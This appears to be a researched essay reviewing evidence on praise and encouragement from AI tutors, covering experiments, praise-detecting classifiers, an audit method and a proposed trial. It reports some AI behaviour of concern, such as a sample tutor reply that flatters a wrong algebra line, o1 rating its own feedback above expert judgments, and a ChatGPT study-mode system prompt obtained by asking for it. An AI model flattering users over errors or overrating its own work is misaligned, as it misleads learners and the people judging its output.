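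This is reassuring if an AI tutor praises easy work. A student who reads "Great job!" after adding 7 and 5 won't feel insulted if she never asks why the tutor praised her. But Mishra's participants used the computers of twenty years ago. A student who has spent an hour explaining her reasoning to a chatbot may well wonder what it thinks of her.

*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) describes a study in which students who thought a computer had commented on their essays discounted its praise. They assumed the program gave everyone the same compliments.

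### One tutor, two labels

Vu and colleagues tested whether the same tutoring feels different when students think it comes from a machine. Twenty-seven students from introductory programming courses each had two tutoring sessions of about half an hour by text chat, in which they read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what the code did. The same researcher wrote the replies in both sessions, but the students believed that one tutor was human and the other was an AI. To explain the "AI" tutor's slow replies, the team told students that they had slowed it down to give them time to reflect.

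The tutor followed a script of suggested phrases that included plenty of praise. It might say "Nice work, you did that without help!" after a correct first attempt, or "Great job, that was a particularly tricky one" when a student got the answer after a struggle.

After each session, the students filled in a questionnaire based on self-determination theory. The table shows the median scores.

| What students rated | Maximum score | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | p-value |
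|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for their autonomy | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Feeling of competence | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.805 |
| Relatedness to the tutor | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

The researchers made four comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.0125 (0.05 ÷ 4). None of the differences met that standard. The clearest difference was in relatedness, and much of it came from the statement "The tutor cares about me". In interviews, 11 of the 27 students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care.

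The competence scores matter more to the argument for encouragement, because praise is supposed to motivate students by making them feel capable. The median score was the same for both tutors, but the scale had only two questions, and 27 students are too few to rule out a modest difference.

The students disagreed about the praise. One valued remarks like "nice thinking" from the AI tutor as a sign that they were on the right track. Another, who had started with little confidence, said the AI's compliments made success seem possible. But four students found the human tutor more motivating. One of them recalled more compliments from the human, although the same person had followed the same script both times. Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor, and one said of working with an AI, "I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge".

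Towards the end of long sessions, the tutor offered to give students the answer. Three students found this discouraging because they thought it showed a lack of confidence in them, and two of the three were describing a tutor they believed was an AI. So some students read low expectations into a message they think a machine wrote, which Mishra's participants seemed reluctant to do.

The experiment may understate the difference between human and AI tutors. Vu and colleagues did not check whether students believed the labels, and several students remarked that the human tutor sounded like an AI. The tutor also knew which role to play for the first ten students and could have behaved differently without meaning to. The researchers hid this from the tutor for the remaining students.

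Vu and colleagues cite research in which people found identical messages less supportive when they thought an AI had written them. They did not measure learning themselves, but they cite a meta-analysis that found no significant overall difference in learning between students who received feedback from AI and those who received it from humans, although the results varied widely. Students may therefore be able to learn from a tutor whose warmth they doubt, but the meta-analysis compared feedback as a whole, so it can't show what the praise contributed.

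### A robot that praises effort

An experiment in Dutch classrooms tested whether praise is more convincing when it comes from something with a face. It took place between December 2016 and May 2017, with 44 children aged 6 to 10 at two sites of a Montessori school. The children worked individually, whenever they liked, on physics tasks with a balance scale and later a ramp. A computerised voice gave them instructions through headphones and praised their effort with remarks such as "I see you tried your best!"

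At one site, a small humanoid robot called Zeno appeared to speak these words, smiling and looking at the child as it praised her. At the other, the children heard the same voice give the same praise without a robot.

Before and after the experiment, the children rated their agreement, from 1 to 4, with statements about whether people can become smarter. Average agreement with the growth-mindset statements rose from 3.4 to 3.8 among the 20 children with the robot and from 3.2 to 3.3 among the 24 without it. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases was not, so the researchers acknowledge that the results don't necessarily show that the robot made the difference.

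Each version of the system was also used in only one classroom. If one teacher had spent those months telling pupils they could learn from their mistakes, the results would look much the same. The researchers talked to the teachers and found no sign of major differences of this kind between them, but could not rule them out.

The experiment is even weaker evidence on whether effort praise from a computer works, since both groups received it. Another 17 children at a different school used a version without praise or a robot, and their scores hardly changed (3.5 before and 3.4 after). Any difference between them and the other children could be due to the school rather than the praise. The praise also came with short lessons about mindset. For example, a child who succeeded at an easy task and then chose an easier one might hear that she could learn more from a difficult one.

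The researchers reported only what the children believed, not how long they persisted or how much physics they learned. In Li and Bates's studies, children's mindsets were unrelated to their school grades, so a change in belief is weak evidence of a change in learning.

### Compliments, insults and memory

If a computer's praise motivates people, it might also lead them to pay more attention and remember more. *Criticism or Praise?* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004) tested this with 134 university students, who read 30 trivia facts on a computer and then answered multiple-choice questions about them. For some students, the program responded to correct answers with remarks like "Wow! You are doing a fine job!" and to wrong ones with "Please try again". For the others, it responded to correct answers with a neutral "OK" and could respond to wrong ones with "No, what is wrong with you".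 Some students in each group only read these remarks, while others also heard them through headphones.

After answering some unrelated questions, the students wrote down every fact they could remember. The praised students recalled 9.32 facts on average and the criticised students 10.10. The difference, about 0.15 standard deviations in favour of criticism, was not significant. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 in favour of praise to 0.5 in favour of criticism. Overall, the two groups also did not differ significantly in how motivated or able they felt, but the praised students rated the computer as nicer.

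The paper's abstract reports better recall after text-only criticism, but the detailed results don't support this. Neither criticism overall nor its interaction with the text-only format had a significant effect on recall. The format itself did affect recall, with students who only read the remarks recalling 10.83 facts, compared with 7.96 for those who also heard them. Bracken and colleagues suspect the voice seemed stilted, and there was a short pause before it spoke.

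No group in the experiment received neutral remarks throughout, so praise and criticism could both have helped or both have done harm. Still, there was no sign that enthusiastic compliments helped people remember more than open rudeness did.

Lipnevich and Smith (2008), in *Response to Assessment Feedback*, ran a larger experiment in which 464 college students wrote an essay. Some received no feedback, and others received detailed comments that they believed came from either their instructor or a computer. The researchers also varied whether students received praise and whether they received a grade.

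The detailed comments were strongly related to improvement in the essays and worked best without a grade or praise. Vu and colleagues report that students performed about equally well whether they thought an instructor or a computer had written the comments. The students who dismissed the computer's praise were in a follow-up study.

This is some of the best evidence against adding compliments to automated feedback, because the researchers deliberately varied the praise in a large group of students. It fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory that praise distracts people from the task. But Lipnevich and Smith describe the influence of grades and praise as complex, so the result does not mean that praise always hurts. They measured improvement in essay scores after feedback, which does not show whether students could write a better essay on another topic without help.

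### Encouragement or a question

A tutor can use a spare sentence to encourage a student, but it could also use it to make her think. Petrova (2025), in *An AI chatbot's feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning*, describes an experiment by Jiaqi Yin and colleagues that compared the two. A chatbot taught 93 college students about the human heart and blood vessels in 15 short modules. After each module, the students judged how well they had understood it, and the chatbot replied in one of three ways:

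- Students in the reflective group received questions about their own learning, such as "What is the most challenging part?"
- Students in the encouraging group who said they had understood might read "Great! I believe you will do better in the future learning." Those who said they had struggled might read that they should not be discouraged, since difficulty is normal at first.
- Students in the neutral group always read "Let's take a break first and then continue with our learning."

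After the lesson, the students took a retention test on the facts and a transfer test with unfamiliar problems. The reflective and encouraging groups both remembered more facts than the neutral group. On the transfer test, the reflective group did better than the other two. Students in the reflective group were also the most accurate at judging which of their answers were right.

The group that received encouraging replies remembered more than the neutral group, even though those replies contained nothing about the heart. This is the strongest evidence here that encouragement from a chatbot can improve learning, and it counts against the view that only information helps.

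However, the neutral reply was odd. When a student said she was lost, the chatbot told her only that it was time for a break, and this could happen up to 15 times. Some students may have found that irritating or concluded that the chatbot was ignoring them. If so, the encouraging group might have done better because its replies were less off-putting. A third group that simply moved on to the next module would have helped to settle this.

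The encouragement was also quite different from what an AI tutor might write about a student's work. It was scripted and praised neither ability nor effort. "Great!" is generic praise, and the sentence after it is a hopeful prediction. The reply depended on how well the student thought she had understood, so a confident student could be congratulated even if she had misunderstood how the heart pumps blood.

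With about 31 students per group, the experiment had an 80% or better chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate effect of encouragement on transfer. The students took the tests right after the lesson, so it is unclear whether either kind of reply would have helped them a week later.

The students wore a device that used light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, which indicates brain activity. Those whose chatbot encouraged them had more activity in the supramarginal gyrus, a region that helps people process emotional cues and understand what others think and feel. They may have treated the encouragement as a social message. But this region can also be active for other reasons, and a student can process a kind remark without believing it.

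### Feeling encouraged and learning less

Feedback improved both motivation and revisions in the essay trial by Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, but motivation and performance do not always improve together. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI feedback, and the kind that felt more encouraging led to lower test scores.

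The researchers recruited 199 American college students online to study the multimedia principle, the idea that people learn better from words and pictures than from words alone. The students worked through 13 practice tasks and received feedback written by OpenAI's GPT-5. One group received layered feedback, which pointed out strengths, encouraged the student and gave hints after the first attempt. These students received the answer and an explanation only if they were still wrong after another attempt. The other group received the answer and an explanation immediately.

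| Measure | Layered feedback | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Felt encouraged (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 3.95 |
| Felt independent (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.32 |
| Mental effort (1 to 9) | 6.84 | 6.17 |
| Tasks with three or more submissions | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Final test, adjusted for first test (out of 20) | 10.40 | 11.24 |

All five differences were statistically significant. The layered group felt about half a standard deviation more encouraged (d = 0.55) but scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on the final test. A company that chose between the two versions by asking students how encouraged they felt would have picked the one that led to lower test scores.

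The experiment doesn't show that encouragement caused the lower scores, because the layers also delayed the answer and could leave students without an explanation. Eight of the 13 tasks were multiple choice, and a student in the layered group who guessed correctly on the first attempt received comments on her strengths and some advice for further learning. In the other group, she would also have read why the answer was right.

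Cao and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes with a mediation analysis. This estimates how much of a difference between groups passes through some intermediate step, by multiplying two figures. Layered feedback raised feelings of encouragement by 0.45 points, and each extra point of encouragement went with a test score 0.50 points higher:

0.45 × 0.50 ≈ 0.22 points on the test

They did the same for the other steps. The second-to-last row shows what remains after subtracting the four steps from the total. The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

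| Possible step between layered feedback and the test | Estimated effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Feeling more encouraged | +0.22 |
| Feeling more independent | +0.05 |
| More mental effort | −0.02 |
| More tasks with three or more submissions | −0.19 |
| Everything else | −0.90 |
| Total | −0.83 |

By these estimates, encouragement raised scores slightly, but something else about the layered feedback lowered them by much more. The missing or delayed explanations are an obvious candidate. Even the small benefit is doubtful, because the study did not control how encouraged students felt, and they rated the feedback only after taking the final test. Students who found the test easy may have rated the feedback more favorably as a result. If the benefit was real, it was only 0.22 points on a 20-point test, or about 0.09 standard deviations.

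The layered feedback also resembles what many teachers would recommend, which is to encourage the student, give a hint and let her try again. It may still work better in other subjects or on a test taken weeks later. In this experiment, students took the same test before and after a single practice session.

### When praise stays the same or everything changes

Some trials of AI feedback can't measure the effect of praise, though they seem relevant to it. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) followed 329 students in a university design and programming course for a semester. The students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and received AI feedback on their drafts. One group received direct instructions for improvement, another reflective questions, and a third a mixture of both.

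Every student's feedback began with a summary and a section on the strengths of the work, and the researchers kept the content and tone of these sections the same for all three groups. Only the suggestions differed, and they took the form of direct instructions, reflective questions or a mixture of both. Students revised their drafts in 21.1% of cases after direct instructions, 12.1% after reflective questions and 27.5% after the mixture. The groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in the quality of their finished materials.

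Alsaiari and colleagues think the comments on strengths may have helped keep confidence high in all three groups, but every group received those comments, so the trial can't show what would have happened without them. The trial is more informative about reflective questions, the alternative to encouragement. They led to the fewest revisions and made no measurable difference to the quality of the finished work, although similar questions helped students apply what they had learned in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Asking students to reflect may help more when they are studying new material than when they have a draft to finish.

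Trials of complete AI tutors have the opposite problem of changing too much at once. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) describes a trial at the University of Maryland that randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. Students in those courses were less engaged and got lower grades. Even without praising students, an assistant can change how much work they do themselves, how often they ask their professor for help and how closely they read the textbook. The difference in grades is therefore weak evidence about the effect of encouragement, and would have been even if the grades had been higher.

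### Ability and effort praise from a machine

None of these experiments assigned students to receive ability, effort or generic praise from a language model and then tested what they had learned. *I Have to Praise You Like I Should?* (Allan, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2022) compared ability and effort praise from a social robot after a challenging task, but it measured what people thought of the robot.

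People who tended to see human traits as fixed preferred the robot when it praised ability, while those who tended to see them as changeable rated it favourably whichever kind of praise it gave. This suggests that people notice the difference between the two kinds of praise when a machine gives them, even if they don't think the praise is sincere.

A company that chose the wording its users rated highest could end up praising ability if enough of them had a fixed mindset.

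## What an automated tutor should say and how to test it

People who disagree about praise would still agree on much of a tutor's reply. None of them wants the tutor to tell a student that a wrong answer is right, or needs it to comment on her intelligence. They would also accept a reply that names a step she got right and gives her something to do next. The evidence for these four pieces of advice varies.

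| Advice | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never praise a wrong answer as right | Strong in logic, thin in experiments | A student can't fix a mistake she doesn't know about, but the closest experiment had only 24 participants |
| Name what she did correctly | Moderate | It shows her what to keep, but researchers have rarely tested it separately from other feedback |
| Give a next step | Strong | Feedback with more information had larger effects, and advice made criticism less discouraging |
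| Leave out comments on intelligence | Moderate | The benefit is probably small and the evidence comes from human praisers, but the advice costs nothing to follow |

In support of naming correct steps, Chen and colleagues note from their own teaching that students who hear only that an answer is wrong sometimes change the parts that were right.

Students seem to learn best when they have to work out the next step themselves. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a chatbot that responded to each error by guiding students to the right answer with questions. Their learning improved, and they were more interested and less frustrated, although they spent nearly twice as long practising. Written explanations helped less. Explanations of each student's own errors were not detectably better than generic ones, and neither kind reliably beat showing the correct answer.

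### Effort praise and how often to praise

Researchers disagree about whether tutors should praise effort. Dweck favours praising effort and strategy, while Hattie and Timperley count "Great effort" among remarks that distract from the task. In experiments where people gave the praise, effort praise did better than ability praise by about 0.2 standard deviations, but these experiments don't show that it does better than information without praise. Strategy praise is the safer choice because it also gives the student information.

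Opinions also differ on how often to praise. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* cites one study in which students rated feedback about themselves as the least useful kind, and another in which students still wanted praise to keep them motivated. Agostini and Picasso quote a feedback framework's warning that indiscriminate praise "can appear insincere". Most experiments have compared the content of praise, and few have examined its frequency. The rule of confirming routine steps without praise is therefore only an inference from research on praise for easy work.

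### One wrong line and two replies

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x + 2) = 21 and writes 3x + 2 = 21. She has multiplied the x by 3 but not the 2. The line should read 3x + 6 = 21, which gives x = 5. If she continues from her own line, she will get x = 19/3. A poor reply would be:

> "Great start! You're clearly good at algebra, and I can see how hard you're working. You're nearly there, so keep going!"

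"Great start!" praises the line that contains the mistake. "You're clearly good at algebra" is ability praise, which she may doubt once she finds out that the line was wrong. The remark about hard work has no basis, because the tutor has seen a single line. "Keep going" probably does the most damage, since it sends her on to subtract 2 from both sides. A better reply would be:

> "You multiplied the x by 3, which is right. But 3x + 2 isn't equal to 3(x + 2). Put x = 1 into each and compare. What else does the 3 need to multiply?"

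- The first sentence tells her what to keep. It is a fact about her work and barely a compliment.
- The second states the error openly, so she can't mistake the reply for approval.
- The third lets her check the tutor's claim. She gets 5 from her own expression and 9 from the original, and she can use the same test whenever she expands a bracket.
- The question points her to the 2 without giving away the 6.

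Chen and colleagues' rubric scores feedback from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria. For acknowledging what a student understands, a reply earns 2 points if it names important correct elements, 1 if it offers only a vague "Good job" and 0 if its praise is unwarranted. The poor reply would score 0 on this criterion, on identifying the error and on guidance. It could still earn full marks for concealing the answer and for its conversational tone, for a total of 4 out of 10. Anyone using such a rubric should therefore look at the separate scores as well as the total.

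When the student corrects her line, the tutor can reply "Yes, 3x + 6 = 21" and leave it there. Praising her for testing a number would be slightly dishonest, because the tutor suggested it. If she tests one on her own in the next problem, the tutor could truthfully write, "You checked that with a number before moving on, and you found the mistake."

### Effort praise needs a record of effort

A tutor that praises effort is guessing unless it has some record of the work, such as the student's attempts, the hints she opened or the lines she revised. Even that record can mislead, because a student who made seven attempts may have been guessing, and one who spent ten minutes on a problem may have been on the phone for part of it. A revision that fixed an error is better evidence, and the tutor can mention it: "You went back and changed your second line after the hint."

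Some tutors already have such records. *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* (Khan Academy, 2026) describes a test in which developers gave the chatbot Khanmigo a summary of each student's recent attempts and results. Students' success on the next problem, which they did without help, rose by 3.4% across 608,000 conversations. The test was not about praise, but it shows that a tutor can use a student's history.

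A model given a record may still use it poorly. When Khan Academy first added the log of the student's whole session, it found no measurable improvement. After developers converted the log to plain text and included conversations from the previous 24 hours, student engagement rose by about 5%.

A model can also overlook a student's earlier answers even when they are in the dialogue it is given. Hirunyasiri, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of GPT-4 and Human Graders in Evaluating Praise*, asked GPT-4 to judge the praise in 30 invented tutoring dialogues. In one, a student gave three wrong answers before the right one, and most of the human graders thought the tutor praised her more than she had earned. GPT-4 judged the praise sincere, apparently because it considered only the final answer.

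### Software that recognises praise

A developer who wants to control an automated tutor's praise first has to detect it. Much of the work on detecting praise comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers built an online lesson for human tutors called *Giving Effective Praise*. The lesson teaches that praise should be sincere, specific, immediate, authentic (not repeated often) and focused on the learning process.

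Hirunyasiri and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could apply these criteria. The table shows how often three human graders agreed with each other and how well GPT-4, given some examples, matched their majority verdict. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.

| Criterion | Agreement among people | GPT-4's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
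| Sincere | 84% | 0.67 |
| Specific | 73% | 0.85 |
| Immediate | 69% | 0.80 |
| Authentic | 89% | 0.71 |
| Focused on process | 64% | 0.67 |

GPT-4 found all the praise that the graders considered sincere, but they rejected half of what it labelled sincere. People disagreed most about whether praise focused on the process, the distinction that matters most to Dweck's advice. For example, GPT-4 classified a compliment on a student's "keen ability to recollect and apply" principles as ability praise, as many psychologists might, while most graders classified it as process praise.

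Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Can I Improve?*, set models a finer task, which was to highlight the words that praise effort or outcome. They used 129 responses from 65 volunteer tutors. Of these, 59 praised only effort, 22 only the outcome, 31 both and 17 neither. The researchers scored each highlight by comparing it with the words that experts had marked:

score = correct words ÷ (correct words + 0.2 × extra words + missed words)

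If experts marked four words and a model found three of them but added five others, it would score 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6, because each extra word counts one-fifth as much as a missed word. With two examples in its instructions, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.46 for effort praise and 0.68 for outcome praise. Further training on 65 of the responses raised these scores to 0.64 and 0.84. Outcome praise is easier to find because it mostly uses stock phrases such as "Good job".

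These detectors were not built to catch ability praise, which Lin and colleagues left out because the volunteers had produced only one example. One model answer in their instructions marked only "Great job" in the response "Great job! You are a genius!" The follow-up, *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios*, added ten responses with person praise and used a language model to write more training examples. Detection improved, but the test set contained only five real cases.

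In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked the simpler question of whether each of 216 tutor responses was effective praise by the lesson's standards. The best version of GPT-4 agreed with experts 88% of the time, but a program that approved every response would have agreed 72% of the time, because the experts approved 155 of them.

They then had 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment site judge responses with and without AI advice. The researchers chose the responses so that the advice was right 80% of the time. Without advice, the tutors were right 70% of the time and the others 71%. With the most detailed advice, the figures rose to 73% and 77%, so both groups would have done better by always following the AI. Tutors overruled correct advice more often than the others did, but wrong advice misled both groups.

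All of this software measures whether praise follows the lesson, which ranks effort praise above outcome praise. The evidence that this ranking helps students learn is modest, so a high score doesn't show that a tutor's praise does any good.

### Less generic praise in Tutor CoPilot

Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that suggests replies to human tutors while they chat with students. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2024) tested it with 783 tutors and 1,013 American students in grades 3 to 6, and gave about half of the tutors access. Students passed the short test at the end of the lesson in 66% of sessions with tutors who had access, compared with 62% of the other sessions. Among tutors rated lowest before the trial, access raised the pass rate from 56% to 65%.

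The researchers used trained classifiers to sort about 241,000 of the tutors' messages. Tutors without the tool used generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" about 10% more, while tutors with it asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more. The trial can't show whether cutting generic praise helped students learn, because the tool offered several strategies, and Wang and colleagues say they measured the effect of offering the tool rather than the effect of any one strategy.

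The change in praise was also small. Generic encouragement appeared in roughly 12% of messages, so a 10% relative difference is about one message in a hundred. Students' ratings of how much their tutor cared about their progress did not change significantly. That is mildly reassuring for designers who want less routine praise, although students often switched between tutors and may not have noticed any difference.

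### What makers of AI tutors publish

OpenAI says that study mode, a version of ChatGPT for learning, runs on custom instructions. In *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked ChatGPT for these instructions and got what appears to be a copy. They tell ChatGPT to be "warm, patient, and plain-spoken" and to limit exclamation marks and emoji. A fuller copy, which baoyu posted in *ChatGPT Study Mode System Prompt*, also tells it to correct mistakes charitably and immediately, but has no rule about praise. OpenAI may have changed the instructions since.

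*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025) lists the 25 statements that educators used to rate AI tutors. A tutor scores well on one statement for acknowledging when all or part of a student's response is correct, and on another for giving feedback "in an encouraging way". No statement mentions praise for ability or for work that doesn't deserve it, so a tutor that told every student they were brilliant might still score well on encouragement.

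The same evaluation gives a reason not to rely on students' ratings. Educators who played students found Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goals, but experts who later read the conversations preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor.

*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) lists the measures Khan Academy uses for its AI tutor, Khanmigo. They include students' success on the next problem, their engagement and how often Khanmigo gives away an answer. None covers praise. The closest is a count of the tutor's mathematical errors, which include accepting a student's invalid work. A language model does the counting and misses about 41% of the conversations that contain an error. Khan Academy plans to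 improve it.

### An audit of praise

A school or developer could check a tutor's praise directly. They would need a few hundred pieces of real student work, about half of them wrong, with the errors already identified.

1. Collect the tutor's reply to each piece and count how many replies contain praise, and of which type.
2. Repeat the count for wrong answers only. Note separately whether each reply praises the mistake itself and whether it states the error, since a reply can fairly praise one step and correct another.
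3. Submit the same work with a different description of the student, as *Marked Pedagogies* did, and compare the praise and the corrections. Submit some of it twice with the same description as well, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next.
4. Continue some of the conversations with a student who objects. One of the simulated students in Kasneci and Kasneci's test asks, "Are you telling me my notes are wrong?" The correction should survive the question.

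If a tutor replies to 200 wrong answers and praises the mistake in 10% of those replies, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about four percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a serious problem but not to rank two similar tutors.

If software does the counting, its errors can distort the result. Udeshi and colleagues adjust their figures for this. A simple version of such an adjustment is:

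true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

Suppose a detector flagged 7% of a tutor's replies as praising a mistake, and had the same error rates as Khan Academy's error counter, with 5% false alarms and 41% misses. The share of replies that actually praised a mistake would be (0.07 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.41), or about 3.7%, and roughly two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

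People should therefore label a sample by hand before they see the software's labels, since wrong advice easily misled the participants in *AI Knows Best?* The detector should not be the model that wrote the replies, because Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 scored its own feedback higher than human experts did. However, they cite research suggesting that using a different model may not remove this kind of bias.

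An audit of the wording can't show whether students use the feedback. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) proposes recording whether students act on a tutor's advice and whether they apply it correctly. For the student with the bracket, that would mean checking whether her next line was 3x + 6 = 21.

### The missing experiment

To find out what praise adds, researchers need to change only the praise. Suppose four groups of students use the same tutor, with the same hints and corrections. After a correct answer that took several lines of working, every student reads, "Yes, x = 5. The 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket." The tutor then adds one more sentence, which differs by group.

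| Group | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "That was question four." |
| Generic praise | "Great job on that." |
| Effort praise | "You worked hard there." |
| Ability praise | "You're good at this." |

The sentences are equally long, so no group gets more attention than another. The effort praise has some basis because the student has written several lines of working. The neutral sentence is dull but unlikely to annoy students.

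Students then attempt a hard task, with equations such as 4(x − 3) − 2(1 − x) = 3x + 7. Researchers should confirm that most students fail at first, which critics doubted had happened in the Harbin studies. The tutor then teaches everyone the method in the same words. Students can stop whenever they like, and researchers measure persistence by how long they continue. A week or more later, students take a test without the tutor, with both equations of the same kind and unfamiliar problems. The graders don't know which group each student was in.

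Each student has to stay in one group throughout the test. Khan Academy usually assigns conversations, rather than students, to the versions it is testing, so the same student could be told "You worked hard there" on Monday and "You're good at this" on Tuesday. Researchers could not then link her later test score to either kind of praise.

The experiment should be able to detect an effect of d = 0.1, which would move the average student to about the 54th percentile of the comparison group. Such a gain is small, but changing a sentence costs almost nothing. By the rule of 16 ÷ d², this takes 1,600 students per group, or 6,400 in all. Two adjustments could change that number:

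- If one student in five misses the delayed test, researchers would need to start with 2,000 per group.
- If scores on a test beforehand correlate at 0.7 with the final scores, adjusting for them would cut the requirement roughly in half, because 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

Researchers should also name their main comparisons in advance. Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and a standard correction for testing all six would raise the required sample size to about 2,400 students per group.

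Even d = 0.1 may be optimistic. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that a full year of tutoring with Tutor CoPilot might raise standardised test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, even though that tool changes much more than one sentence. Detecting an effect that small would take nearly 28,000 students per group. A test on the material the tutor had just taught should be more sensitive. Khan Academy's tests cover hundreds of thousands of conversations, so a large company would have less trouble finding enough students than getting the same students to sit a test a week later.

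If students who received effort praise did better on the delayed test than both the neutral and ability groups, Dweck's advice would gain support it now lacks for automated tutors. If all three kinds of praise beat the neutral sentence by similar amounts, encouragement would matter more than its wording. If none did, designers could leave praise out without reducing learning much, because the 95% interval around each difference would extend only about 0.07 standard deviations either way. The experiment would not test the danger of false praise, because the tutor would never praise a wrong answer.
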